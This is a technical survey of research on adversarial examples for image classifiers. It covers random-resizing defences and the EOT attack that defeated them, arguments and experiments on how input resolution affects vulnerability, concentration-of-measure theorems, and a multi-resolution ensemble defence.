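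They tested the defence on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all their networks had classified correctly. With no attack, random resizing and padding left between 97.3% and 99.3% of the answers correct. When attackers did not know about the defence, how well it protected Inception-v3 depended on the attack. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two iterative attacks that search for very small perturbations, reduced accuracy to 0% without the defence, but accuracy with it was 98.3% and 96.9%, respectively. One-step FGSM was harder to stop, as in the segmentation experiments. At a perturbation of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, the defence raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%.

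Random resizing combined with adversarial training came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defence competition. Xie and colleagues also considered attackers who knew about the defence. Their strongest attack optimised a perturbation against a fixed set of patterns and reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 32.8%. They thought it "computationally impossible" to attack all 12,528 patterns together.

The attacker does not have to go through every pattern, because the attack needs only the average gradient, and a random sample is enough to estimate it. Errors in the individual estimates tend to cancel out over many steps. Drawing new patterns each time also prevents the perturbation from fitting a few patterns at the expense of the rest, as happened with the fixed set.

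Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied EOT to the defence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% without changing any pixel value by more than 0.031 (about 8/255). They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten random trials, and they could make it output a wrong label of their choice every time. The same method defeated another defence based on random cropping and rescaling.

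Arnab and colleagues connect such failures to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. The random size fails as a key if one perturbation works for nearly all sizes, because the attacker then doesn't need to guess it. These attacks assume access to the network's gradients. Random resizing can still stop an attacker who has prepared a perturbation for one fixed size, so the high accuracies against unaware attackers are real, but they are weak evidence of how well the defense resists determined ones.

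A defender could try to make attacks harder by choosing from a wider range of sizes. Xie and colleagues kept the range narrow, with a largest size only 1.1 times the original, because a wider range would significantly reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. The pictures that Athalye and colleagues made with EOT kept their wrong labels at sizes up to 1.4 times the original, even with rotation and noise added. Random resizing alone is therefore not enough, because the network stops recognising ordinary pictures reliably before the sizes vary enough to stop the attack.

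## Why more input pixels can make a network easier to attack

Resizing the whole picture to a higher resolution gives the attacker more pixels to change, while zooming in at a fixed input resolution does not. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) argue that the extra pixels alone make ordinary networks easier to fool, because of how engineers set the weights before training.

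### One neuron with many inputs

Suppose a single neuron multiplies each of d input values x(i) by a weight w(i) and adds up the products. Before training, the weights are random. The standard method gives them a typical size of 1/√d so that the output doesn't grow with the number of inputs. If the input values are about 1 in size, the output is too, because the products have random signs and mostly cancel.

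An attacker with an l-infinity limit of ε raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. All d changes then push the output the same way:

change in output = ε · sum over i of |w(i)| ≈ ε · d · (1/√d) = ε·√d

Random noise of the same size moves the output by only about ε, because its effects mostly cancel, as the picture's own products do.

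A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 input values, and a 256×256 one has 196,608. The square root of the number of inputs rises from 55 to 443, so the same ε moves the output eight times as far. The table shows the effect on a neuron that chooses between two classes by the sign of its output. It uses invented values: every input has size 1, every weight has size exactly 1/√d, and ε is 0.004.

| Width and height in pixels | Input dimension d | √d | Change in output | Outputs whose sign the attack can reverse |
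|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 55 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 64 | 12,288 | 111 | 0.44 | 34% |
| 128 | 49,152 | 222 | 0.89 | 62% |
| 256 | 196,608 | 443 | 1.77 | 92% |

Whether a larger image is easier to attack depends on how we measure the size of the perturbation. To move the output by a fixed amount, the attacker needs a per-pixel change ε proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. Going from 32 to 256 pixels per side therefore reduces the l-infinity size 8-fold and the MSE 64-fold. The l2 size, ε·√d, stays the same and shrinks only relative to the l2 norm of the image, which grows with √d.

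Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar argument in 2014, but they treated the size of the weights as fixed, which implies growth in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d by accounting for weights that shrink as d increases.

### From one neuron to a convolutional network

The theorem extends this result to networks of convolutional and fully connected layers, with or without strides, that use the ReLU function, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. For a very small perturbation, the most that an l-infinity attack can add to the loss is

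increase in loss ≈ ε · sum over inputs of |slope of the loss for that input|

These slopes make up the gradient that FGSM uses. They depend on the slopes of the logits, which the proof estimates by following paths through the network.

A change to one input value reaches a logit along many paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or nothing if a ReLU on the way outputs zero. Initial weights average zero and have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, and the proof assumes that each ReLU is off half the time, regardless of the weights. On average, each neuron on a path therefore multiplies the squared contribution by

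(2 / number of inputs) · (1/2) = 1 / number of inputs

Suppose we walk backwards from the logit, picking one of the current neuron's inputs at random at each step. The probability of taking a particular path is the product of these same fractions. The walk always ends at some input value, so the probabilities of all paths add up to 1. The sum of the logit's squared slopes over all inputs therefore averages 1, regardless of the network's depth and layer widths. In a CNN, the walk is about equally likely to end at any input value, except near the borders. Each squared slope then averages 1/d, which gives a typical slope of 1/√d, as for the single neuron.

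The theorem covers networks only at initialisation. Training makes the weights depend on the pictures and on one another, so only experiments can show whether the growth persists after training. The theorem also excludes residual connections, such as those in ResNet-50, because they don't have random initial weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues still expect the same principles to apply to them.

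Average pooling is another exception. When a layer averages *a* values, each has a fixed weight of 1/*a*, which is smaller than the typical random weight of 1/√*a*. A second theorem shows that such a layer divides the slopes by √*a*. In networks that end in global average pooling, *a* grows with the picture because the layer averages over the whole last feature map. Doubling the picture's width and height doubles both √*d* and √*a*, so the two effects cancel. The theory therefore predicts that the slopes of a plain CNN of this kind do not grow with resolution at initialisation.

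Training weakens this protection. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CNNs on CIFAR-10 for each of three ways to reduce feature maps: average pooling, max pooling (keeping the largest value) and strides. All the networks were about equally accurate. Those with average pooling were the most robust, but less so than the theory predicted, and their slopes were about ten times as large after training as at initialisation. The images were all the same size, so the test doesn't show whether the predicted cancellation survives training.

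### Enlarging CIFAR-10 by copying pixels

To test the effect of input dimension after training, the team enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. At 256, each original pixel becomes an 8 × 8 block of identical pixels. This enlarges the whole picture without adding detail.

They trained a separate CNN for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength. All the networks had eight convolutional layers and the same number of weights. For larger images, they spaced the kernel weights further apart so that a kernel covered about the same part of the scene at every size. The networks used only max pooling, so the exception for average pooling did not apply.

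The attack was PGD with an l-infinity limit of 0.08% of the pixel range. In the networks without adversarial training, the sum of the absolute slopes on test pictures grew in proportion to √d. Vulnerability, the share of pictures whose predicted label an attack can change, rose with this sum, though slightly less steeply at 256 pixels. Accuracy on unperturbed pictures was the same at every size.

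Each setting had only one network, and the error bars show variation over the last 20 passes through the data rather than between training runs. Even so, the regular trend over four sizes is hard to explain by chance. The perturbations were only about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so saving the image in an ordinary format would erase them.

Longer training made the networks more vulnerable. At 256 pixels, the test loss began to rise after about 50 passes through the data, though accuracy kept improving, and vulnerability rose with the loss. Stopping when the test loss was lowest gave a less accurate but more robust network.

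The slopes also behaved differently on the training pictures, where they shrank and stopped depending on the picture's size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training pictures, networks tend to return to the large slopes they had at initialisation. Part of the difference may simply be that the slope of the loss is close to zero when a network gives the correct label almost 100% probability, as it probably does for most training pictures by that point in training.

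### Why identical copies help the attacker

Suppose a neuron reads two copies of one pixel with the value x. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the copies contribute x to the output. Weights of 3 and −2 also contribute x, so the two neurons give the same answers on every intact picture. But an attacker can change the copies separately. The most that a perturbation of size ε can do is

0.5·ε + 0.5·ε = ε for the first neuron

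3·ε + 2·ε = 5·ε for the second

Ordinary training doesn't correct the second neuron. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, and the two inputs are always equal, so both weights change by the same amount. Their difference stays at 5 unless training also shrinks all weights at every step, as many training recipes do. The example is only a rough guide to a CNN, whose kernels use the same weights at many positions.

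Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, study a more general version of the problem. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values but, by the estimates they report, neighbouring pictures differ along only about 9 to 32 independent directions. A network learns from the pictures how to respond along those directions but has little to guide it along the rest.

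For two-layer networks that separate two classes, adding dimensions without useful information provably leaves accuracy on intact data unchanged but lets smaller perturbations fool the network. The l-infinity size needed approaches zero as the number of extra dimensions grows. Training images with a higher resolution than their detail requires are one example of data with such dimensions.

The proof assumes that training has converged and that the extra dimensions contain some random variation, but exact copies contain none. In that case, according to Haldar and colleagues, the weights left over from initialisation would become negligible if training continued indefinitely. Real training stops earlier, so they can still matter. For the copied CIFAR-10 pictures, these weights are therefore a more likely cause than the mechanism in their proof.

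### Adversarial training or smaller pictures?

A network that reads the copied pictures could protect itself by averaging each block of identical pixels. Adversarial training encourages solutions of this kind. For small ε, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that training on equal numbers of intact and perturbed pictures amounts to minimising

loss + (ε/2) · sum over inputs of |slope of the loss for that input|

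The added term penalises the weights 3 and −2 five times as heavily as 0.5 and 0.5.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, stronger adversarial training reduced the growth of vulnerability with √d and eventually removed it. Accuracy hardly changed until the growth had nearly disappeared, then began to fall. At a given accuracy, adversarially trained networks for all four input sizes were about equally vulnerable, as if each first shrank its images back to 32 × 32 pixels.

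The team used photographs with real detail to test whether adversarial training on full-size pictures has any advantage over simply shrinking them. They merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 broader ones, collected about 80,000 pictures at 256 × 256 pixels, and made smaller copies. Vulnerability again grew with resolution. But with adversarial training, networks given the full-size pictures achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness than those given the shrunken ones.

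Shrinking an image leaves an attacker fewer pixels to change, but it also discards useful detail. Adversarial training can limit the network's response to perturbations while keeping that detail. The result comes from a task with only 12 classes and very small perturbations, so the advantage of adversarial training could be smaller on full ImageNet or against stronger attacks.

### Larger perturbations on ImageNet

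*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) reports a similar comparison on ImageNet at 56, 112 and 224 pixels. Pan and Zufelt call these versions crops but made them by resizing, so the object's share of the frame should be about the same. They trained ResNet-18 and attacked it with FGSM, PGD and two other methods, using l-infinity limits from 2/255 to 16/255.

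Without a defence, accuracy under attack was between 0% and 3.1% at every resolution, so Pan and Zufelt drew no conclusion about input size. Even their smallest perturbation limit was about ten times the one Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used. When nearly every attack succeeds, comparing accuracy can't show whether one resolution is more vulnerable than another. Measuring the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image would avoid this problem.

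Pan and Zufelt's results on easier datasets partly support the idea that networks are more robust when they read smaller images. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, undefended networks that read 14-pixel images resisted attacks better than those that read 28- or 56-pixel images, with one exception. On CIFAR-100, 32 pixels did better than either 16 or 64. Enlarging the pictures to 64 pixels gave the attacker more values to change without adding detail, while shrinking them to 16 removed detail that the network needed to tell 100 classes apart. Pan and Zufelt measured accuracy under attack, so a network that was less accurate to begin with would also look less robust.

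They then added two defences that process the picture before it reaches the network: JPEG compression and total variance minimisation (TVM), which smooths the picture. On ImageNet, larger pictures did better with either defence when perturbations were small, but their accuracy fell faster as perturbations grew. A resolution of 224 pixels remained the best with TVM even at 16/255, but did very poorly with JPEG compression at 8/255 and above.

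These results reflect both the network's vulnerability and the accuracy lost to the defences themselves. On handwritten digits at 14 pixels, for example, TVM often lowered accuracy more than the attack had. How the resolutions rank when a defence is used is therefore poor evidence for or against the √d argument.

### Later results on random networks

Other researchers have proved how close the nearest adversarial example is to an input x when a network has random weights. These results usually concern two-class networks that classify by the sign of a single output. The l2 distance is typically about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the picture's Euclidean length. If pixel values have a typical size of 1, ‖x‖ is about √d, so this distance is about 1 at any resolution. This agrees with the result for a single neuron, where the l2 size of the perturbation stays constant as resolution rises and the change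 per pixel shrinks.

The early proofs covered only fully connected networks. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that following the gradient over roughly this distance flips the output's sign in most random networks whose layers get narrower with depth. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one gradient step is enough in a two-layer network, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to deeper networks.

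*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proved that in extremely wide random networks, perturbations much smaller than ‖x‖/√d are unlikely to work. The proof covers networks with convolutions, pooling and residual connections, but it does not show that adversarial examples exist at that distance. The paper also measured the distance to adversarial examples in trained networks. On handwritten digits, it was close to the distance in random networks. On CIFAR-10, training reduced it to about a third, so a trained network can be considerably easier to attack than the theory for random networks suggests.

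Daniely (2025) later proved, in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, that random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth have adversarial examples close to their inputs, but gave no method for finding them. In that theorem, d is the number of channels (values per pixel), not the total number of input values. A colour photograph has only three channels, which makes the theorem's bound on the distance to an adversarial example larger than the photograph's Euclidean length. The theorem therefore does not show that small perturbations of photographs can be adversarial.

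Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reached a distance of about ‖x‖/√d with d as the full input dimension, and showed that a single gradient step finds the perturbation. Their argument needs three facts about a random network. The output is at most some constant A in size, its gradient has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2A/C from the picture. Moving that far against a positive output's gradient, and following the gradient as it changes, lowers the output by at least

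(2A/C) · (2C/3) = 4A/3

This is more than A, so the sign must change. A more technical version of the argument covers the single step.

The theorem requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, and a fixed number of layers. The number of channels must not grow too much from one layer to the next, and even the input needs enough channels relative to the number of positions. Colour photographs and ResNet-50 fit these conditions poorly, because ResNet-50 goes from 3 channels to 64 in its first layer and has 2,048 at the end.

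In all these proofs, the effect comes from the network, since they hold for almost any fixed input. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) find in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that real photographs also become easier to attack as resolution rises, but they do not establish whether the architecture or the geometry of the data is responsible.

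## The same photographs attacked at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied resolution without changing the scene by shrinking each large image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. The larger versions contain detail that the smaller ones lack, whereas enlarging CIFAR-10 pictures by copying pixels adds no detail.

### Datasets, networks and attack

The team used three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of seeds from 15 kinds of vegetable, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten image generators, including Midjourney and Firefly, and the classifier must identify which generator produced each image.

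They trained four architectures: three CNNs (ResNet-50, a small MobileNet and a small EfficientNet) and CLIP's image encoder with a small classifier on top. Each had four versions: one with no defence, one with adversarial training, one that first compresses the picture as a JPEG, and one that first removes noise. With four resolutions and three datasets, this makes 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

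The attack was an untargeted PGD with practically no limit on the size of the perturbation. It took up to 5,000 small steps and stopped as soon as the network's label changed, which gives the MSE of one successful perturbation for each picture. MSE90 is the smallest MSE that is enough to change the label of 90% of the pictures the network had classified correctly.

The table gives MSE90 in millionths for six of the combinations.

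| Dataset and network | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Reduction, 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, MobileNet | 12.5 | 3.01 | 0.945 | 0.449 | 28-fold |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 8-fold |
| Food-30, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet | 6.36 | 3.52 | 2.27 | 0.758 | 8-fold |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 | 6.93 | 1.92 | 0.0821 | 0.0526 | 132-fold |
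| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 51.5 | 8.13 | 0.935 | 0.219 | 235-fold |

On these two datasets, MSE90 was lower at 400 pixels than at 64 for all 32 combinations of architecture and defence. The square root of MSE gives a typical change per pixel value. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30, this change falls from 4.5 to 1.9 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. For the undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB at 400 pixels, it is 0.06 of a step, so saving the picture in an ordinary 8-bit format would probably erase most of the perturbation.

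Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise the trend using the most robust network at each resolution. By this measure, MSE90 fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. The ResynthDB figure compares an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 pixels with CLIP and JPEG compression at 400. The MobileNet's own MSE90 fell about 340-fold, so choosing the best network each time hides much of the decline.

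They suggest that the effect is strongest on ResynthDB because the classifier has to rely on weaker clues there. A generator's traces in an image may be faint and fine-grained. If so, a larger picture preserves more of them, and a very small perturbation can disturb them.

### Easier by which measure?

To convert an MSE to an l2 length, multiply it by the input dimension d and take the square root:

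l2 = √(d · MSE)

From 64 to 400 pixels, d rises 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000, so the l2 length shrinks only if MSE90 falls by more than a factor of 39. Here are the same six rows converted to l2.

| Dataset and network | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, MobileNet | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
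| ResynthDB, EfficientNet | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

On Food-30, the l2 length of the perturbation rises between 64 and 400 pixels for all twelve combinations of CNN and defence. On ResynthDB, it rises for all four versions of EfficientNet, falls for seven of the eight versions of MobileNet and ResNet-50, and stays the same for the eighth. Judged by l2 alone, larger food photographs would seem harder to attack.

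Neither measure is neutral, but a fixed MSE is closer to what a viewer might notice, because a fixed l2 length allows less change per pixel as the picture grows. The undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB becomes easier to attack by both measures, which makes it a stronger case than any Food-30 network.

The √d argument from the previous section predicts a constant l2 length and a 39-fold fall in MSE. The undefended MobileNet on Food-30 comes fairly close to this prediction, but most of the other rows do not.

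### Concentration of measure

One proposed explanation for the fall in MSE is concentration of measure, which does not depend on the network. In a space with many dimensions, a region that fills half of the space can lie very close to almost every point outside it.

On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, the points in or within 0.03 of the northern hemisphere cover 51.5% of the surface. In 12,288 dimensions, they cover more than 99.7%. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so with that many coordinates a typical one is only about 0.009 in size, and almost every point lies within 0.03 of the equator.

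Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a theorem about images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each image is a point in a cube with d dimensions. Suppose that a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a certain class. The rest of the cube, extended by a distance ε in every direction, then covers everything except a volume of at most

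exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Only images in this uncovered volume are safe from perturbations of length ε. Let U be the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube, where 1 means that the images are spread evenly. The safe volume can hold at most U times its own size in images of the class, so

share of images misclassified or open to attack ≥ 1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(This version of the formula includes Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' correction of a misprint in the original.) With U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is at least 99.3% for any classifier. A perturbation with an l2 length of 1 has an MSE of 81 millionths at 64 pixels and 2 millionths at 400. If U stayed bounded, the theorem would therefore predict that the necessary MSE shrinks as resolution rises.

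### Why the theorem guarantees nothing for real pictures

In images with U = 1, every pixel value would be chosen at random. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are similar, so a class fills only a tiny part of the cube and U is enormous.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how tiny. For each class, they fitted a d-dimensional box around all the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary, and calculated

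λ = −ln(volume of the box) / d

A typical side of the box has length exp(−λ), compared with 1 for the cube. On VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 for images 32 pixels wide to 2.91 at 96 pixels, so a typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB.

If all the images of a class lie in a box, the density must reach at least 1/volume somewhere in it, so U is at least exp(λ·d). Putting this into the theorem, with ε² = d · MSE, shows that the guaranteed share can be no higher than

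1 − exp(d · (λ − π·MSE)) / (2π·√(d·MSE))

The theorem's lower bound on the share of vulnerable images is above zero only if MSE exceeds roughly λ/π. For Food-30 at 64 pixels, λ averages 1.53, so the MSE would have to exceed about 0.49. Replacing the whole image with mid-grey would produce an MSE of at most 0.25, and the largest MSE90 at that resolution is 0.000316. For small perturbations, the bound is therefore a large negative number, which any share would satisfy.

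The estimates of λ are rough. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the team made at least 30,000 altered copies per class and stopped at 96 pixels, where d is already 27,648. At that size the images barely outnumber the dimensions, so the box is probably too thin in some directions, and part of the rise in λ may be an artefact. But the theorem fails by such a wide margin that a much smaller λ would lead to the same conclusion.

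The networks are not necessarily safe just because the guarantee is empty. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to an exponentially small volume. They call this property concentration, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rename it localisation to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. One does exist if the regions are also far enough apart.

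Pal and colleagues give an example with two classes on a sphere. Points in the first class have distances from a fixed point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates them. A perturbation of length 0.01 can push only about a tenth of the first class across the cut, in any number of dimensions. The second class is even safer in high dimensions, because nearly all its points lie far from the cut.

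It is very hard to measure whether photographs of different classes are separated like this. In Food-30 at 96 pixels, λ averages 2.27 for single classes and is 1.86 for the whole dataset. Most of the squeezing is therefore common to all food photographs and does little to separate classes such as pizza and macarons.

Earlier measurements on small images also suggest that geometry is not the main obstacle. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that concentration of measure was not the sole reason for the vulnerability of existing classifiers. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated that concentration does not rule out a classifier that withstands attack on more than 93.7% of CIFAR-10 images when perturbations are limited to 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. The estimate does not show that a training method could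 find such a classifier.

### Enlargement and the best possible classifier

Shafahi and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability more to the data than to the number of dimensions. They considered handwritten digits enlarged b times in width and height by copying pixels, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. An attacker can enlarge any perturbation of the small picture in the same way, which multiplies its l2 length by b and leaves its MSE unchanged. Changing the copies separately does not help against a classifier that averages them. The MSE needed to fool the best possible classifier is therefore the same at every size.

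With adversarial training, the l2 length of the perturbations that the networks could withstand doubled each time the image width doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, as it should for the best possible classifier. Ordinary networks fell short of this and were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same input dimension (3,136 and 3,072). Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. The team attributes this to the greater complexity of the photographs, which are less tightly clustered than the digits.

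As the image width grew 6.25-fold, the l2 length of the perturbation that fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30 grew 2.6-fold. This is between the √d argument's prediction of no growth and the enlargement theorem's prediction of 6.25-fold growth. But the larger food photographs have extra detail, so the theorem does not determine how robust a classifier of them could be.

### Choosing the wrong label

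An attacker who wants one particular wrong label has a smaller region to reach. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem to this case. If the classifier assigns at least a fraction V of the cube to every class, the attacker can first extend the target region until it fills half of the cube, and the rest of the argument is as before. By their formula, the first step takes an extra l2 distance of about

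√(ln(1/V) / π)

For a class that fills 1/30 of the cube, the extra distance is 1.04 at any resolution. At a fixed MSE, the total l2 length grows with √d, so the extra distance eventually becomes negligible by comparison. The argument again requires a bounded U, so only the experiments can show whether it holds for real pictures.

The table shows the MSE a targeted attack needed to succeed on 90% of pictures, divided by the MSE an untargeted attack needed to do the same, for the most robust network at each resolution.

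| Dataset and target | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average target | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed, hardest target | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30, average target | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30, hardest target | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB, average target | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB, hardest target | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

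Because the l2 norm is proportional to the square root of MSE, the l2 norm of a perturbation for an average target was 1.5 to 2 times that of an untargeted one. The ratio generally fell as resolution increased on VegSeed and Food-30. On ResynthDB it fell and then rose again, which the team attributes to numerical fluctuations in extremely small perturbations. The networks also changed between resolutions on that dataset, which may be as important a cause. The attack found perturbations for every pair of original and target classes.

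As resolution increased, the extra MSE shrank on all three datasets, but the extra l2 length for an average target on Food-30 grew from 1.7 at 64 pixels to 3.2 at 400. In the theorem, the extra distance is the same at every resolution.

### What else changes with resolution

When the whole picture is resized to 400 pixels instead of 64, the attacker has more pixels to alter, but each object is also 6.25 times as wide and shows finer detail. ResNet-50's last feature map grows from 2 × 2 positions to 13 × 13. Any of these changes could affect how large a perturbation has to be to cause a misclassification.

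The set of images used to calculate MSE90 also changes with resolution, because the attack was tried only on images the networks classified correctly, and the networks were usually less accurate at low resolution. The images they still classified correctly at low resolution may be easier ones, where the correct class leads by a large margin, which would make the low-resolution networks look more robust. When the team also counted ordinary errors, the high-resolution networks could still be more accurate under very small perturbations, because they started from a higher accuracy.

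Adversarial training may itself have favoured small images. Its attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If that size was the l2 length of each step, as is usual in l2 PGD, no training perturbation could be longer than 2.0. That limit corresponds to an MSE of 326 millionths at 64 pixels but only 8 millionths at 400, so the networks for large images would have trained against much smaller changes per pixel. This cannot explain the decline in the undefended networks.

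CLIP provides a partial control because the software resized every picture to 224 pixels before encoding. The encoder's input resolution, its internal grid and the apparent object size therefore stayed the same. MSE90 for the undefended version still fell 6.5-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB, so the effect does not require a larger object or feature map. If the attack changed the pixels before resizing, either the extra pixels or the extra detail could be the cause. If it changed them afterwards, the attacker always had the same number of values to change, so the number of pixels cannot be the cause.

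### Robust networks at a higher test resolution

Another way to reduce these differences is to keep one trained network and change only the test resolution. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) did this with eight ConvNeXts and vision transformers they had adversarially trained at 224 pixels with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet pictures with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table shows the percentage of pictures that their best ConvNeXt classified correctly.

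| Largest change to any pixel | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

Although a fixed l-infinity limit makes the attacker stronger at higher resolution, all eight networks were most accurate under attack at 256 or 288 pixels, where they scored 0.2 to 2.2 points higher than at 224. This fits the FixRes calculation that test objects match the average size of training objects at about 277 pixels.

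Most of the gain comes from higher accuracy before the attack, not from better resistance to it. With perturbations of 4/255, 73.9% of initially correct answers remain correct under attack at 224 pixels, 74.5% at 256 and 73.6% at 288. With perturbations of 8/255, the share falls from 40.1% at 224 pixels to 36.1% at 320. Higher resolution therefore does help the attacker when the perturbations are large enough, but with smaller ones the higher starting accuracy outweighs this advantage.

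These results are compatible with the four-resolution study. MSE90 excludes pictures that the network misclassifies without an attack, so it cannot measure a gain in ordinary accuracy. The size ranges also differ, since going from 224 to 288 pixels increases the input dimension by 65%, while going from 64 to 400 increases it 39-fold.

Singh and colleagues had the same difficulty with l2. To keep the allowed change per pixel constant, they raised the l2 limit in proportion to image width, starting from 2.0 at 224 pixels. With that adjustment, higher resolution improved accuracy under l2 attacks only marginally.

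Their best figure at 4/255, 57.3%, is no longer close to the record. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a model with about a billion parameters that reaches 71% under AutoAttack with the same limit, and 83.9% without an attack. That model was trained on about 5 billion examples, so its lead is not evidence about resolution. Developers also use several resolutions in adversarial training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes a CLIP model trained in stages at 112, 224 and 336 pixels, with two, three and four PGD steps respectively. The team chose 336 pixels to match the input of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Because the attack became stronger as the resolution increased, this training does not isolate the effect of resolution on robustness either.

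## A defence that reads the image at several resolutions

An attack computed for an image at one resolution often fails at another, so a network that reads several resolutions at once might be harder to fool. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built such a network in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They reported that, without adversarial training, its robust accuracy (the percentage of images it still classifies correctly under attack) was close to or above the best published figures. A stronger attack later removed most of that robustness.

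The idea for the defence came from human eyes, which constantly make small movements and see less detail away from the centre of gaze. A person recognises an object from a stream of slightly different views, while a classifier usually gets one sharp image. In the forum post *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), Fort presented solving adversarial attacks as a small version of aligning AI systems in general.

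### Twelve channels from one picture

The defence takes a 32 × 32 picture from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and makes four copies, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. It then enlarges the smaller copies back to 32 pixels. These copies lose detail, but the object's apparent size and its share of the frame stay the same.

The software also adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to 3 pixels, and slightly alters its contrast and colours. The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are several times the attacker's limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. The software then stacks the four colour copies into one 12-channel image and enlarges it to 224 pixels for a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet.

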